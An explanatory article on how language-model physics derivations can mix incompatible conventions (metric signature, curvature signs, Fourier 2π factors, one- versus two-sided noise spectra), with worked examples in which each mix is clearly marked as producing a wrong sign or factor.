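# Mixed conventions in physics derivations written by language models

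## What a physics convention is and what mixing two of them does

In physics, a convention is a free choice among equivalent ways of writing the same physics. For example, an author can give time a plus sign or a minus sign in the spacetime metric, and can count an oscillation in cycles or in radians. Texts that use different conventions contain different formulas with the same physical meaning. A translation rule is the substitution that turns a formula in one convention into the equivalent formula in another. A derivation, the chain of equations that leads from assumptions to a result, can use both conventions if its writer applies the translation rule when switching between them. A mixed derivation uses formulas from two conventions without applying the rule, so it can end with a wrong sign or a stray numerical factor even though each line is correct under some convention. Language models,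 the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, now write physics derivations, and mixing conventions is one way those derivations go wrong.

### A photon with a missing 2π

A photon with a frequency f of 500 THz, or 5 × 10¹⁴ cycles per second, has an energy of E = hf = 2.07 eV, where h is Planck's constant, 4.136 × 10⁻¹⁵ electronvolt-seconds. Many texts instead write E = ħω, which gives the same energy because ω = 2πf is the angular frequency in radians per second and ħ = h/2π.

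Suppose a derivation states that the energy is ħ times the frequency, and on the next line that the frequency is 500 THz. Each line is true for some meaning of "frequency", but together they give 0.33 eV, which is too small by a factor of 2π. Checking the units doesn't reveal the error, because h and ħ have the same units and a radian is a pure number. The size of the result looks reasonable too, because 0.33 eV is an ordinary energy for an infrared photon. Converting E = hf into E = ħω requires replacing both h with ħ and f with ω = 2πf, but the writer replaced only h.

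Physicists differ in where they put factors of 2π. *Quantum measurements in fundamental physics* (Beckey, Carney and Marocco, 2023), a guide to the quantum noise of detectors, reserves Greek letters for angular frequencies and the Latin f for ordinary ones. Its first interferometer example also writes the wavelength of light as 1/ω, which is the usual wavelength divided by 2π, and the phase shift as x/λ, where most textbooks have 2πx/λ. These two changes cancel exactly, but a reader who put a usual wavelength of 600 nm into the phase formula would get a result too small by a factor of 2π. *An Ahistorical Approach to Elementary Physics* (2020) instead keeps h and f and writes the 2π explicitly in the exponent of the wave.

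### Why a measurement cannot depend on the choice

An observable is a measurable quantity, and its value must be the same in every convention. A convention fixes how symbols relate to instrument readings, so changing it changes both the formula and the quantities that go into it, without changing the reading. For example, physicists combine the energy E and momentum **p** of a particle of mass m into one four-component object p. Some books use p² = m² and others use p² = −m². With the speed of light set to 1, both expand to E² = |**p**|² + m², which is the only relation an experimenter can test.

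Another example is the action, a number that mechanics assigns to every conceivable path of a particle. The real path is one where this number is stationary, in simple cases a minimum or a maximum. *An Ahistorical Approach to Elementary Physics* points out that the action's sign is a convention, since the trajectories are the same whether the extremum is a minimum or a maximum. The paper calls the historical choice regrettable and suggests that physicists made it before anyone knew about rest energy.

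Quantities in the middle of a calculation can change with the convention. *Quantum Radiation from Black Holes* compares its signs with those of Robert Wald's textbook on general relativity and finds that the scalar curvature, a standard measure of how spacetime bends, has the opposite sign, while the energy density is positive in both. Maybee (2021), in *On-Shell Physics of Black Holes*, makes a related distinction between the change in a body's momentum, which one can measure directly, and the gravitational potential, which one cannot, even though the potential contains everything needed to predict the motion. The freedom there is mostly in the choice of coordinates, but the same point applies to conventions. Two derivations that disagree about an intermediate quantity may both be right.

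### The families that matter

The metric is the rule that combines intervals of time and space into a single spacetime interval. Its signature is either mostly minus, (+,−,−,−), or mostly plus, (−,+,+,+), and the choice affects the signs in equations throughout relativity and particle physics.

A Fourier transform rewrites a function of position or time as a sum of waves. The transform and its inverse together need a factor of 1/2π per dimension. Authors put the whole factor in one of the two, split it between them, or move the 2π into the exponent. They can also choose either sign for the exponent.

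A normalization convention fixes the overall size of objects whose size has no physical meaning of its own. Quantum states of definite momentum need one, and so do generators, the matrices used to build a symmetry group. Some authors set the trace of a generator's square to ½ and others set it to 1, and the value of the coupling constant changes to compensate.

Electromagnetism has three common systems of units. The potential at distance r from a charge q is q/r in Gaussian units, q/(4πr) in Heaviside–Lorentz units and q/(4πε₀r) in SI units, where ε₀ is the vacuum permittivity. Natural units set constants such as ħ and the speed of light c to 1, so they disappear from the formulas.

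Careful authors list their choices on a conventions page. Hartle printed his at the end of *Spacetime Quantum Mechanics and the Quantum Mechanics of Spacetime*, lectures given in 1992. Jenkins (2008) put his at the front of his doctoral thesis, *Topics in Theoretical Particle Physics and Cosmology Beyond the Standard Model*, as Maybee did. Bai and Huang (2016) list theirs in a full appendix to *More on the Bending of Light in Quantum Gravity* so that readers can reproduce the results.

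| Text | Metric signature | Where the 2π of the Fourier transform goes | Constants set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckey and colleagues | mostly plus | 1/2π on the frequency integral | ħ and c |
| Hartle | mostly plus | 1/2πħ per dimension on the momentum integral | ħ and c in some sections, c alone in another |
| Jenkins | mostly minus | 1/√(2π) per dimension on both legs | ħ and c |
| Maybee | mostly minus | 1/2π per dimension on the momentum integral | c |
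| Bai and Huang | mostly minus | 1/2π per dimension on the momentum integral | ħ and c |

No two rows agree, although the five texts come from neighbouring parts of theoretical physics. The choices are also largely independent, so a reader can infer little about a text's factors of 2π from its signature. Hartle and Maybee use opposite signatures but, once ħ is 1, normalize momentum states identically, with a factor of (2π)³ times twice the energy. Beckey and colleagues use Hartle's signature but omit that factor to make comparison with non-relativistic results easier.

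Some conventions are chosen for a reason. Maybee keeps ħ visible because his thesis derives classical physics as a limit of quantum physics, which requires counting powers of ħ. Bai and Huang note that the mostly minus signature is common in perturbative particle physics, and *Quantum Radiation from Black Holes* says that mostly plus is popular among gravity theorists because they want spatial distances to be positive. Other choices are a matter of taste. Beckey and colleagues call their mostly plus metric that of "civilized people". Jenkins lists some of his conventions and calls the rest "the standard ones in the literature", though the conventions in the table vary from paper to paper.

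### Translating

Bai and Huang switch between the two signatures by replacing the metric with its negative everywhere. As a result, their starting formula for general relativity, the Einstein–Hilbert action, has the opposite sign from the one in Wald's book, a difference they note and explain.

Most of the work in switching signatures is finding out how the switch affects other quantities. *Weyssenhoff fluid dynamics in general relativity using a 1+3 covariant approach* (2007) has an appendix that lists the effects quantity by quantity, so that readers can compare its results with papers that use the other signature. For instance, a velocity in relativity can be written with a raised or a lowered index, and only the lowered version changes sign. *Aspects of astrophysical particle production and beyond the Standard Model phenomenology* (2019) gives similar lists and warns that the switch,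 though simple in principle, "can lead to confusion". It also mentions two reference works whose source files contain a toggle for printing the same physics in either signature.

### Four cases

A formula that looks wrong compared with a textbook's may therefore be correct, depending on which conventions the rest of the derivation uses.

An unusual convention causes no error if the writer keeps it throughout. Jenkins uses the box symbol □ for a certain combination of second derivatives in time and space, and defines it with the opposite sign from most texts that share his signature. His equation for a free particle of mass m is therefore (□ − m²)φ = 0 instead of the usual (□ + m²)φ = 0. Someone who used the usual equation with Jenkins's definition would get a particle whose squared mass is negative.

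A paper can also switch conventions correctly by announcing the switch and carrying out the translation. Hartle tells readers that he sets ħ to 1 in three of his sections and restores it in the one on semiclassical predictions. Bai and Huang use what they call a "hybrid convention" for collisions. They label the photons' spin states as if all particles were flowing in, but print formulas for two particles going in and two coming out. This puts extra minus signs in several places, which they warn the reader about and derive in a footnote.

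In *Observables and amplitudes for spinning particles and black holes*, Maybee, O'Connell and Vines (2019) note that their definition of a scattering amplitude, the quantity used to compute the probability of a collision, omits a factor of i that earlier literature includes. They later build gravitational amplitudes by squaring pieces of simpler ones. Because the square of i is −1, omitting the factor changes the sign of the squared pieces, so they insert compensating factors by hand.

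Some unannounced switches of convention do no harm because the factor cancels or has nothing to act on. Beckey and colleagues define the Fourier transform with the exponent e^{+iνt}. Later in the same appendix, they define a noise spectrum with e^{−iνt}, without comment, and then return to the plus sign in the calculation for empty space. The result for empty space is ½ at every frequency with either sign, but a spectrum that differed between ν and −ν would have come out mirrored. Hartle's semiclassical section similarly gives the Schrödinger equation for matter fields without the promised ħ. That omission is harmless for a different reason, which is that anyone can restore a missing ħ by matching units, although this would not work for a missing 2π.

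The remaining case is an unstated switch of convention that changes the result, and two of the conventions pages above are enough to construct an example. Bai and Huang compute how the Sun deflects light. Their potential, as a function of the transferred momentum q, is −8πGMω/q², where G is Newton's constant, M the Sun's mass and ω the energy of the light. Transforming this to ordinary space with their factor of 1/(2π)³ gives −2GMω/r, from which they obtain the classical deflection angle 4GM/b, where b is the distance at which the light would pass the Sun if it went straight.

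Suppose a writer copies the first expression correctly and then applies Jenkins's inverse Fourier transform, which has a factor of 1/(2π)^{3/2} because the other half of the factor is in the forward transform. Both source texts are right and every line is copied correctly, but the potential is now too large by a factor of (2π)^{3/2}, about 15.7. The leading deflection grows in proportion, so the derivation gives roughly 27.6 arcseconds for light grazing the Sun instead of the correct 1.75.

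Astronomers have measured the deflection of starlight many times, so someone would soon notice that error. But a new calculation may have no measured value to compare with.

### What a language model does when it writes a derivation

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. It writes a derivation one token at a time, and each token depends on the user's request and all the tokens produced so far. Developers usually train the model further on problems with checkable answers. Many current models also work through a long draft before answering, and some can call a computer algebra system, which is software that manipulates formulas exactly.

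This procedure does not by itself keep the metric signature fixed. Unless a tool or an explicit instruction fixes it, the model uses whichever convention the preceding text makes likely. Such models learn from literature that contains the same equations in both signatures and with the 2π in every position listed above. Physicists tend to work in one set of conventions for years, so habit gives them some protection against mixing. A model has no single habitual convention, so it can follow a line that fits Bai and Huang's article with one that fits Hartle's lectures, in the same fluent prose and with the same symbols.

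A derivation's fluency is not evidence of whether its result is correct. Someone who wants to use the result in a paper or in the design of an experiment needs to check the conventions as well as the algebra, tracing each convention from the line where it is introduced to the line that gives the final number.

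## Metric signature and curvature signs

Raising or lowering an index uses the metric, so reversing the metric's sign affects much of a relativistic calculation. Momentum with a raised index is p^μ = (E, **p**), where μ runs from 0 (time) to 3. Multiplying by the metric lowers the index and gives p_μ = (E, −**p**) in mostly minus and (−E, **p**) in mostly plus. Curved spacetime adds two more sign choices that are independent of the metric's sign.

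### What the metric's sign changes

Anyone translating between signatures must first decide which quantities to keep the same. *Metric convention conversion table*, an appendix to a particle physics textbook, keeps the position x^μ and momentum p^μ, with raised indices, and the derivatives ∂_μ with respect to time and space. Most of the other rules follow from counting how many times the metric η appears, since each appearance contributes a minus sign. The square p² = η_μν p^μ p^ν contains η once, so p² = m² becomes p² = −m². The wave operator □ = ∂_μ∂^μ also contains it once, so it changes sign too.

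In quantum field theory, the propagator is the factor that a calculation assigns to a particle travelling between two interactions. For a particle without spin, it is i/(p² − m² + iε) in the mostly minus signature, where ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the denominator from being zero. Converting to mostly plus replaces p² with −p², which gives i/(−p² − m² + iε), and taking the minus sign out of the denominator gives −i/(p² + m² − iε). The overall sign and the signs of m² and iε have all changed, so a writer who remembers to change only the sign of m² gets the other two wrong.

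The metric signature is harder to identify from the photon propagator, which is −iη_μν/(p² + iε) in mostly minus and −iη_μν/(p² − iε) in mostly plus. The overall sign is the same in both because η_μν and p² both change sign. Many texts omit the iε, so the two formulas look identical.

Changing the signature doesn't by itself determine whether the gamma matrices, the four matrices in Dirac's equation for electrons and other spin-½ particles, also change. In the mostly minus signature, they obey γ^μγ^ν + γ^νγ^μ = 2η^μν. The textbook appendix keeps that equation in both signatures by multiplying each matrix by −i. *Two-component spinor techniques and Feynman rules for quantum field theory and supersymmetry* (Dreiner, Haber and Martin, 2008) leaves the matrices unchanged instead, so the right-hand side becomes −2η^μν in the mostly plus version of the review.

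Two mostly plus texts can therefore still use incompatible conventions. Suppose a writer takes the Dirac equation (iγ^μp_μ + m)u = 0 from the appendix and the matrices from the mostly plus version of the review. Applying γ^μp_μ twice gives −m² from the equation and −p² from the matrices, so p² = m². In the mostly plus signature, this means E² = |**p**|² − m², which has the wrong sign on the mass term.

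| Quantity | Mostly minus | Mostly plus |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum squared | p² = m² | p² = −m² |
| Wave operator □ | ∂²/∂t² − ∇² | −∂²/∂t² + ∇² |
| Free particle without spin | (□ + m²)φ = 0 | (□ − m²)φ = 0 |
| Its kinetic term in the action | +½ ∂_μφ ∂^μφ | −½ ∂_μφ ∂^μφ |
| Its propagator | i/(p² − m² + iε) | −i/(p² + m² − iε) |
| Photon propagator | −iη_μν/(p² + iε) | −iη_μν/(p² − iε) |
| Wave with energy E and momentum **p** | exp(−ip_μx^μ) | exp(+ip_μx^μ) |
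| Dirac equation, gamma matrices multiplied by −i | (γ^μp_μ − m)u = 0 | (iγ^μp_μ + m)u = 0 |
| Dirac equation, gamma matrices unchanged | (γ^μp_μ − m)u = 0 | (γ^μp_μ + m)u = 0 |
| Electric field from the field tensor F | F_0i | F_i0 |

The table doesn't cover every difference between two books, because authors also make other choices. The appendix also reverses the sign of γ5, the matrix that separates left-handed particles from right-handed ones, and notes that this choice is independent of the metric. The expression that picks out left-handed particles is (1 + γ5)/2 in that book and (1 − γ5)/2 for almost all mostly minus authors. The weak interaction acts only on left-handed particles, so someone who translates the metric but forgets γ5 makes it act on right-handed particles instead. Gauge couplings, the strengths of the forces, also differ in sign between textbooks.

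Wick rotation, which replaces time with an imaginary variable in many quantum field theory calculations, can make the signature look as if it has changed when it hasn't. In mostly plus, the rotation turns the minus sign in the metric into a plus and leaves an ordinary four-dimensional distance. In mostly minus, it leaves a metric that is negative throughout, and writers either keep that metric or reverse its sign during the rotation. The appendix lists both choices as extra opportunities for error. In the usual treatment, the denominator p² − m² becomes −(p_E² + m²), where E marks the rotated momentum. If the writer then drops the E, a correct mostly minus derivation contains a line that looks mostly plus.

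### The wave equation with the wrong box

The simplest mix combines an equation from one signature with a definition from the other. The equation (□ + m²)φ = 0 is correct in the mostly minus signature. For a wave of frequency ω and wavenumber k, which varies as exp(−iωt + ikx), two time derivatives give −ω² and two space derivatives give −k², so □ becomes −ω² + k². The equation then reduces to ω² = k² + m², the usual relation between energy, momentum and mass.

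If a later line of the derivation expands □ as −∂²/∂t² + ∇², the mostly plus definition, the operator becomes ω² − k², and the same equation gives ω² = k² − m². Jenkins's reversed box symbol would cause the same error, but here each source text uses the standard □ for its signature.

For wavenumbers below m, ω² is negative, so ω is imaginary and the wave grows exponentially instead of oscillating. Growth is fastest at k = 0, where the wave increases by a factor of e in a time 1/m. For a pion's mass, about 140 MeV, that time is 4.7 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Above m the waves oscillate, but their group velocity k/ω is greater than the speed of light.

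Mixing conventions causes only a small error at high momentum. At k = 10m, the correct frequency is 10.05m and the wrong one is 9.95m, a difference of one per cent. A derivation that covers only fast particles can drop the mass term at leading order, which removes the error. Theorists also write a negative squared mass on purpose for fields such as the Higgs, whose value is not zero in the lowest-energy state.

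### Three independent signs in general relativity

In general relativity the metric g varies from place to place. The Christoffel symbols Γ describe how the coordinate directions change from one point to the next. Each term in Γ multiplies the inverse metric by a derivative of the metric, so reversing the metric's sign leaves Γ unchanged. The Riemann tensor R^α_βγδ, which fully describes curvature, consists of derivatives and products of Γ, so it doesn't change either. Summing over its upper index and one lower index gives the Ricci tensor R_μν, which is also unchanged because the sum doesn't use the metric.

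The scalar curvature R = g^μν R_μν contains one factor of the inverse metric, so it changes sign with the signature, as *Curvature operators and scalar curvature invariants* (2010) points out. Lowering the Riemann tensor's first index also introduces one factor of the metric, so R_αβγδ changes sign while R^α_βγδ does not. *Gravitational shockwaves on rotating black holes* (2017) works through this for the Newman–Penrose equations, which rewrite general relativity in terms of light rays, and calls it misleading to say simply that those equations stay the same in the other signature. In that paper, an extra sign in the definition of some curvature quantities happens to cancel the sign from the metric.

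Einstein's equation is G_μν = 8πG T_μν, where G_μν = R_μν − ½g_μνR, T_μν contains the energy and momentum of matter, and G without indices is Newton's constant. Changing the signature alone doesn't change the equation. The Ricci tensor R_μν keeps its sign, g_μν and R both change sign so their product stays the same, and *Quantum Radiation from Black Holes* states that T_μν is unchanged too.

Textbooks nevertheless print the equation with both signs, because the metric is only one of three choices. Charles Misner, Kip Thorne and John Wheeler classified textbooks by all three in *Gravitation* (1973):

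- The metric sign is plus for mostly plus.
- The Riemann sign is plus if R^μ_αβγ starts with ∂_βΓ^μ_αγ − ∂_γΓ^μ_αβ, and minus if the author reverses the whole expression.
- The Einstein sign is the one in front of 8πG.

*Quarks to Cosmos* (2024) traces the Einstein sign to the choice of index in forming the Ricci tensor. The Riemann tensor changes sign when its last two indices are swapped, so, as *Classical Physics* (2009) notes, summing over the third lower index instead of the second gives the opposite Ricci tensor. This also reverses the sign of G_μν, so the field equation needs −8πG to describe the same gravitational attraction.

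In this classification, the Ricci tensor equals R^α_μαν times the product of the Riemann and Einstein signs. R^α_μαν already contains the Riemann sign, so that sign appears twice and cancels. The sign of the Ricci scalar R therefore depends only on the metric sign and the Einstein sign.

The same label can stand for different sign conventions. *Gravitation* is (+,+,+) in its own scheme, with a mostly plus metric. *Quarks to Cosmos*, which follows a textbook by Hobson, Efstathiou and Lasenby, also uses the label (+,+,+), but its first plus multiplies diag(1, −1, −1, −1), so its metric is mostly minus. In the *Gravitation* scheme, the conventions of *Quarks to Cosmos* are (−,+,+).

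An author's name doesn't reliably indicate the signature either. Tong uses mostly plus in *General Relativity* and tells students that his notes on quantum field theory use mostly minus. Wald's textbook changes signature for a single chapter. A contributor to the forum thread *Is the sign of the Einstein equation right in Chandrasekhar's Black holes?* lists the signs in the fourth edition of Landau and Lifshitz's text and warns that earlier editions had different ones. *A note on the choice of metric* explains that its author's textbook uses mostly minus for particle physics in the first half and mostly plus for gravity and strings in the second, and says that some errors "will have surely slipped in".

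### A scalar field in de Sitter space

De Sitter space is a universe that contains nothing but a constant vacuum energy. Distances in it grow in proportion to the scale factor a = e^{Ht}, where H is the expansion rate. Cosmologists use it to approximate inflation, the rapid expansion that many of them think took place in the very early universe.

With a positive Einstein sign, the Ricci tensor of this space has a time component of −3H² and three space components of 3H²a² each, in either signature. In mostly plus, R is the sum of the time component multiplied by −1 and the three space components each multiplied by 1/a², which gives 3H² + 9H² = 12H². In mostly minus, both multipliers change sign, so R = −12H².

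The convention sheet for *Staticity, Self-Similarity and Critical Phenomena in a Self-Gravitating Nonlinear Sigma Model* uses a mostly-plus metric, and its field equation in empty space gives R = 4Λ = 12H², where Λ = 3H² is the cosmological constant. *GRQFT conventions* (2015), a sheet for a university course, uses a mostly-minus metric with a positive Einstein sign, and its field equation gives R = −12H².

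The sign of R matters when the wave equation for a field φ contains a term ξR, where ξ is a pure number. This term makes the field respond directly to curvature and acts like a squared mass. For a massless field, ξ = 1/6 is called conformal coupling because the field then behaves as it would in flat space once the expansion has been scaled out.

That property makes it possible to check the sign without trusting any textbook's formula. Define χ = aφ and a new time η with dη = dt/a (this η is unrelated to the metric). For a field with effective squared mass M², a wave of wavenumber k obeys

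χ″ + (k² + M²a² − 2H²a²)χ = 0,

where the primes are derivatives with respect to η. The last term comes from the expansion. The equation reduces to the flat-space one, χ″ + k²χ = 0, only if M² = +2H², which is 12H² divided by 6. Every consistent set of conventions has to give this value, and the sign in front of ξR must adjust to make it so.

| Metric | Einstein sign | Example | R in de Sitter space | Wave equation |
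|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly plus | + | Misner, Thorne and Wheeler | +12H² | (□ − m² − ξR)φ = 0 |
| mostly plus | − | Weinberg (1972) | −12H² | (□ − m² + ξR)φ = 0 |
| mostly minus | + | *GRQFT conventions* | −12H² | (□ + m² − ξR)φ = 0 |
| mostly minus | − | Rindler (2006) | +12H² | (□ + m² + ξR)φ = 0 |

The examples, including relativity textbooks by Steven Weinberg and Wolfgang Rindler, illustrate the signs of the metric and of Einstein's equation. The wave equations follow from those signs and the requirement that M² = +2H².

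Suppose a writer starts from (□ + m² + ξR)φ = 0 with m = 0 and ξ = 1/6, and takes R from *GRQFT conventions*. The equation and the formula for R both use the mostly-minus signature, so checking the signature won't reveal that their curvature signs differ. The equation requires R = +12H², but *GRQFT conventions* gives R = −12H², so the effective squared mass comes out as −2H² instead of +2H².

The two values of M² lead to opposite behaviour. Long waves obey φ̈ + 3Hφ̇ + M²φ = 0, where the dots are derivatives with respect to t. With M² = +2H², the solutions fall off as e^{−Ht} or faster. With M² = −2H², one solution grows as e^{0.56Ht}. If the universe expands by a factor of e⁶⁰, a typical assumption for inflation, the field grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁴ when it should have shrunk by a factor of at least e⁶⁰. The author might then report an instability that doesn't exist.

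### Which sign errors reach the answer

Dreiner and colleagues give a rule for finding which terms change sign relative to the others when the metric signature reverses. Each term in a valid equation picks up a relative factor of (−1)^N, where N counts the metrics, including one for every pair of contracted indices, plus the derivatives, the field strengths and any other quantities that change sign when all their indices are raised. The term □φ has one contraction and two derivatives, so N = 3 and it changes sign, while m²φ has N = 0 and stays the same.

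Mixing metric signatures can introduce a sign error in an equation where some terms change sign with the signature and others do not, such as (□ + m²)φ = 0. If every term changes sign, the sign divides out, so the massless equation □φ = 0 is the same in both signatures and confusing them there causes no error.

A similar rule applies to curvature scalars. A scalar changes sign when the signature is reversed if forming it takes an odd number of raised or lowered indices (*Curvature operators and scalar curvature invariants*). R takes one, so it changes sign. The Kretschmann scalar R_αβγδR^αβγδ, which *Catalogue of Spacetimes* (2009) includes among the basic objects of a metric, takes four and so keeps its sign. If a theory's action contains both R and R², using the wrong signature reverses the sign of one term relative to the other. The error in the de Sitter example would also have gone unnoticed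 around an uncharged black hole or in a universe filled only with radiation, because R is zero in both.

Squaring also hides some sign errors. The probability of a particle collision is proportional to the squared magnitude of its amplitude, so a wrong sign on the whole amplitude has no effect, but a wrong sign on only one of several contributions changes the result. If two contributions are 1 and 0.1, the square of their sum is 1.21, but it becomes 0.81 if the sign of the second is reversed.

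Mixing metric signatures in a propagator can make the amplitude infinite or leave the probability nearly or exactly right. Suppose two particles exchange a third one of mass m, with momentum transfer **q** and no energy transfer. The mostly minus formula, 1/(p² − m²), correctly gives −1/(|**q**|² + m²) when p² = −|**q**|². Using the mostly plus value, p² = |**q**|², gives 1/(|**q**|² − m²) instead, which is infinite at |**q**| = m. At |**q**| = 10m, the resulting probability is only about 4 per cent too high. If the exchanged particle is massless, only the amplitude's overall sign is wrong, so the probability is exactly right.

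A sign error can change one result and leave another intact. The gravitational term in Bai and Huang's action is −2R/κ², where κ² = 32πG, and in the mostly plus signature it would have a plus sign. Copying the plus into their mostly minus action has the same effect as replacing G with −G. Their leading amplitude for light scattering off the Sun is proportional to G, so the probability is proportional to G² and doesn't change. The deflection angle is proportional to G, so light grazing the Sun would bend away from it.

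## Fourier transforms, normalizations and factors of 2π

Squaring an amplitude removes a wrong overall sign but makes a wrong numerical factor worse. An extra factor of 2π in an amplitude becomes an extra factor of about 39.5 in the probability. Such factors come from mixing conventions that set the size of a quantity, and they may have units, such as those of energy, or be pure numbers.

### A transform with two free parameters

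Mathematica lets its users choose a Fourier convention by setting two numbers, a and b. MathWorld's *Fourier Transform*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives the general formula. The transform of a signal f(t) is

F(ω) = √(|b|/(2π)^{1−a}) ∫ f(t) e^{ibωt} dt

and the inverse is

f(t) = √(|b|/(2π)^{1+a}) ∫ F(ω) e^{−ibωt} dω.

The number b sets the sign of the exponent and whether ω is measured in radians or cycles. The number a sets how the factors of 2π are split between the two integrals.

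The product of the forward prefactor N and the inverse prefactor N′ is |b|/2π for every a. This follows from the identity ∫ e^{ibω(t−t′)} dω = (2π/|b|) δ(t−t′), where δ is a spike of unit area at t = t′. By this identity, transforming f forward and back multiplies it by 2πNN′/|b|, which must equal 1. Buoninfante (2016), in *Ghost and singularity free theories of gravity*, traces all factors of 2π to this identity and remarks that people often get confused about when to include them.

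Even experts lose track of factors of 2π. In an appendix on light reflecting from a slab, Beckey and colleagues set the sum of two Fourier integrals equal to δ(t−t′), although each integral alone equals 2πδ(t−t′). The error rescales the coupling between the light and the slab but doesn't change the form of the equations, so it matters only to someone who wants the coupling's numerical value.

The rules for transforming convolutions and products depend on the same choices. The convolution of two signals, (f∗g)(t) = ∫ f(t′) g(t−t′) dt′, describes, for example, a signal g after an instrument with response f has blurred it. Writing e^{ibωt} as e^{ibωt′} times e^{ibω(t−t′)} splits the double integral in its transform into a product of two single integrals, F/N and G/N. The transform also has one prefactor N, so the result is FG/N. The same argument applied to the inverse transform shows that the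 transform of an ordinary product fg is N′ times the convolution of F and G.

Parseval's theorem relates the integral of the squared signal to that of the squared spectrum. Inserting the definition of F and using the identity above gives ∫|F|² dω = (2π)^a ∫|f|² dt, where the factor (2π)^a doesn't depend on b. The rule for derivatives depends only on b, since integrating by parts gives −ibωF as the transform of df/dt.

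| (a, b) | Field | Forward | Inverse | Transform of f∗g | Squared spectrum ÷ squared signal | Transform of df/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | modern physics | 1/√(2π), e^{+iωt} | 1/√(2π) | √(2π) FG | 1 | −iωF |
| (1, −1) | pure mathematics, systems engineering | 1, e^{−iωt} | 1/2π | FG | 2π | +iωF |
| (−1, 1) | classical physics | 1/2π, e^{+iωt} | 1 | 2π FG | 1/2π | −iωF |
| (0, −2π) | signal processing | 1, e^{−2πift} | 1 | FG | 1 | 2πif F |

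The field labels come from MathWorld, and Wolfram Research's documentation for the Mathematica function *FourierTransform* lists the same four settings with similar labels. The labels are a poor guide to what a given physicist does. Of the five texts compared at the start, only Jenkins uses the "modern physics" prefactors. Buoninfante, Maybee, and Bai and Huang all put 1/(2π) per dimension on the momentum integral and no prefactor on the position integral. Buoninfante argues that position isn't generally an angle, so it makes more sense to absorb the 2π of the exponent into the momentum.

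The table also shows that a theorem that is correct in one convention can give a wrong answer in another. MathWorld states that the transform of a product is the convolution of the transforms, with no extra factor, which is true for its convention, (0, −2π). Wolfram Research works through an example with (1, −1), where the convolution needs a factor of 1/(2π). Someone who used MathWorld's theorem in that example would get a spectrum 2π times too large. Omitting the 2π from the derivative rule causes a larger error in equations with second derivatives, a factor of (2π)², or about 39.5.

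The sign of the exponent matters too. According to *Fourier transforms*, a physics department's set of notes, recent physics papers commonly put the plus sign in the forward transform, while engineers put it in the inverse. A derivation that uses the plus sign in both gets f(−t) instead of f(t). That makes no difference to a symmetric signal, but it can put an effect before its cause. For example, if a kick at t = 0 sets off a response that decays as e^{−κt}, the response's transform with the plus sign and no prefactor is 1/(κ − iω). Inverting this with e^{+iωt} gives a response that grows as e^{κt} before the kick and vanishes after it.

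### A Coulomb potential 15.7 times too large

Wolfram Research's *FourierParameters* (1999) warns that a transform and its inverse must use the same parameters. The electric potential of a point charge illustrates the error that results when they differ.

In Heaviside–Lorentz units, the potential φ of a charge density ρ obeys −∇²φ = ρ. A unit point charge at the origin has ρ = δ³(**r**). The Fourier transform of this density, with no prefactor, is 1 for every wavevector **k**. Under the transform, ∇ becomes i**k**, so −∇² becomes k² and the transformed potential is 1/k².

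Going back requires the integral of e^{i**k**·**r**}/k² over all **k**. The factor k² in the volume element cancels the one in the denominator, and integrating over directions gives 4π sin(kr)/(kr). Since the integral of sin(kr)/(kr) from zero to infinity is π/(2r), the total is 2π²/r. The matching inverse has a prefactor of 1/(2π)³, which gives

φ = 2π²/(8π³r) = 1/(4πr),

as it should. A writer who instead takes the inverse from a text with symmetric prefactors multiplies by 1/(2π)^{3/2} and gets

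φ = 2π²/((2π)^{3/2} r) = 1.25/r.

This is (2π)^{3/2}, or about 15.7, times the correct potential, the same factor as in the light-deflection example. Because the factor is a pure number, the wrong result still has the correct units. It may even look familiar, because the potential in Gaussian units is 1/r.

The error shows up when the potential is checked with Gauss's law. The wrong potential gives an electric field of 1.25/r², and multiplying by the area of a sphere of radius r, 4πr², gives an enclosed charge of 15.7 instead of 1.

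The opposite mix, with a symmetric prefactor in the forward transform and 1/(2π)³ in the inverse, makes the potential 15.7 times too small. Omitting a factor of (2π)^{3/2} from the convolution theorem has the same effect. The potential of any charge distribution is the convolution of ρ with 1/(4πr), and with symmetric prefactors in three dimensions, the transform of that convolution is (2π)^{3/2} times the product of the two transforms. A writer who omits this factor and also mixes conventions the first way, which makes the potential 15.7 times too large, gets the right potential because the two errors cancel.

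### Noise per hertz, and noise at negative frequencies

The thermal motion of electrons in a resistor makes the voltage across it fluctuate. Engineers describe this noise with a spectral density, the mean squared voltage per unit of frequency. The Fourier transform of a real signal has a negative-frequency half that mirrors the positive half. A two-sided density spreads the noise over both halves, while a one-sided density assigns it all to positive frequencies and so is twice as large there.

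*Low-noise cryogenic microwave amplifier characterization with a calibrated noise source* (2023) uses the one-sided spectral density of a resistor's thermal voltage noise, 4kTR, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and R the resistance. The root-mean-square voltage over a bandwidth B is then √(4kTRB). *Engineering dissipation with resistive elements in circuit quantum electrodynamics* (2021) uses 2kTR and explains that the 4 becomes a 2 because its density includes negative frequencies. *Statistical Physics* (2013), a course for electrical engineers, derives both and notes that the density is effectively flat at practical frequencies, since at room temperature it falls off only around 6.2 THz.

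For a 1 kΩ resistor at 300 K, the one-sided density 4kTR is 1.66 × 10⁻¹⁷ V²/Hz. Multiplying by a bandwidth of 10 kHz and taking the square root gives 0.41 µV. The two-sided density is half as large, but it covers −10 kHz to +10 kHz, which is 20 kHz wide, so the answer is the same.

A derivation that takes 2kTR from one source and integrates over positive frequencies only, following the other, gives 0.29 µV. Integrating 4kTR over both positive and negative frequencies gives 0.58 µV. Each answer is off by a dimensionless factor of √2, and both are plausible for a circuit of this kind. An experimenter who expected 0.29 µV and measured 0.41 µV might conclude that the amplifier was adding another 0.29 µV, since independent noise voltages add as squares.

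Some factors of this size are physical rather than conventional. *Low-noise cryogenic microwave amplifier characterization with a calibrated noise source* divides the mean squared voltage by 4R to get the power delivered to a matched circuit, which is kTB. The 4 is there because the matched circuit has the same resistance as the source, so it receives half the voltage and a quarter of the squared voltage.

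Shot noise arises in a tunnel junction because current crosses it one electron at a time. The same paper gives the spectral density of this noise as 2e|I|, where e is the electron's charge and I the current. This density is also one-sided, so the two-sided version is e|I|. If both densities use the same convention, shot noise equals thermal noise when the voltage across the junction is 2kT/e, or 52 mV at room temperature. Comparing one-sided thermal noise with two-sided shot noise gives 4kT/e instead. Anyone who used that result to calculate temperature from the measured crossover voltage would get half the true value.

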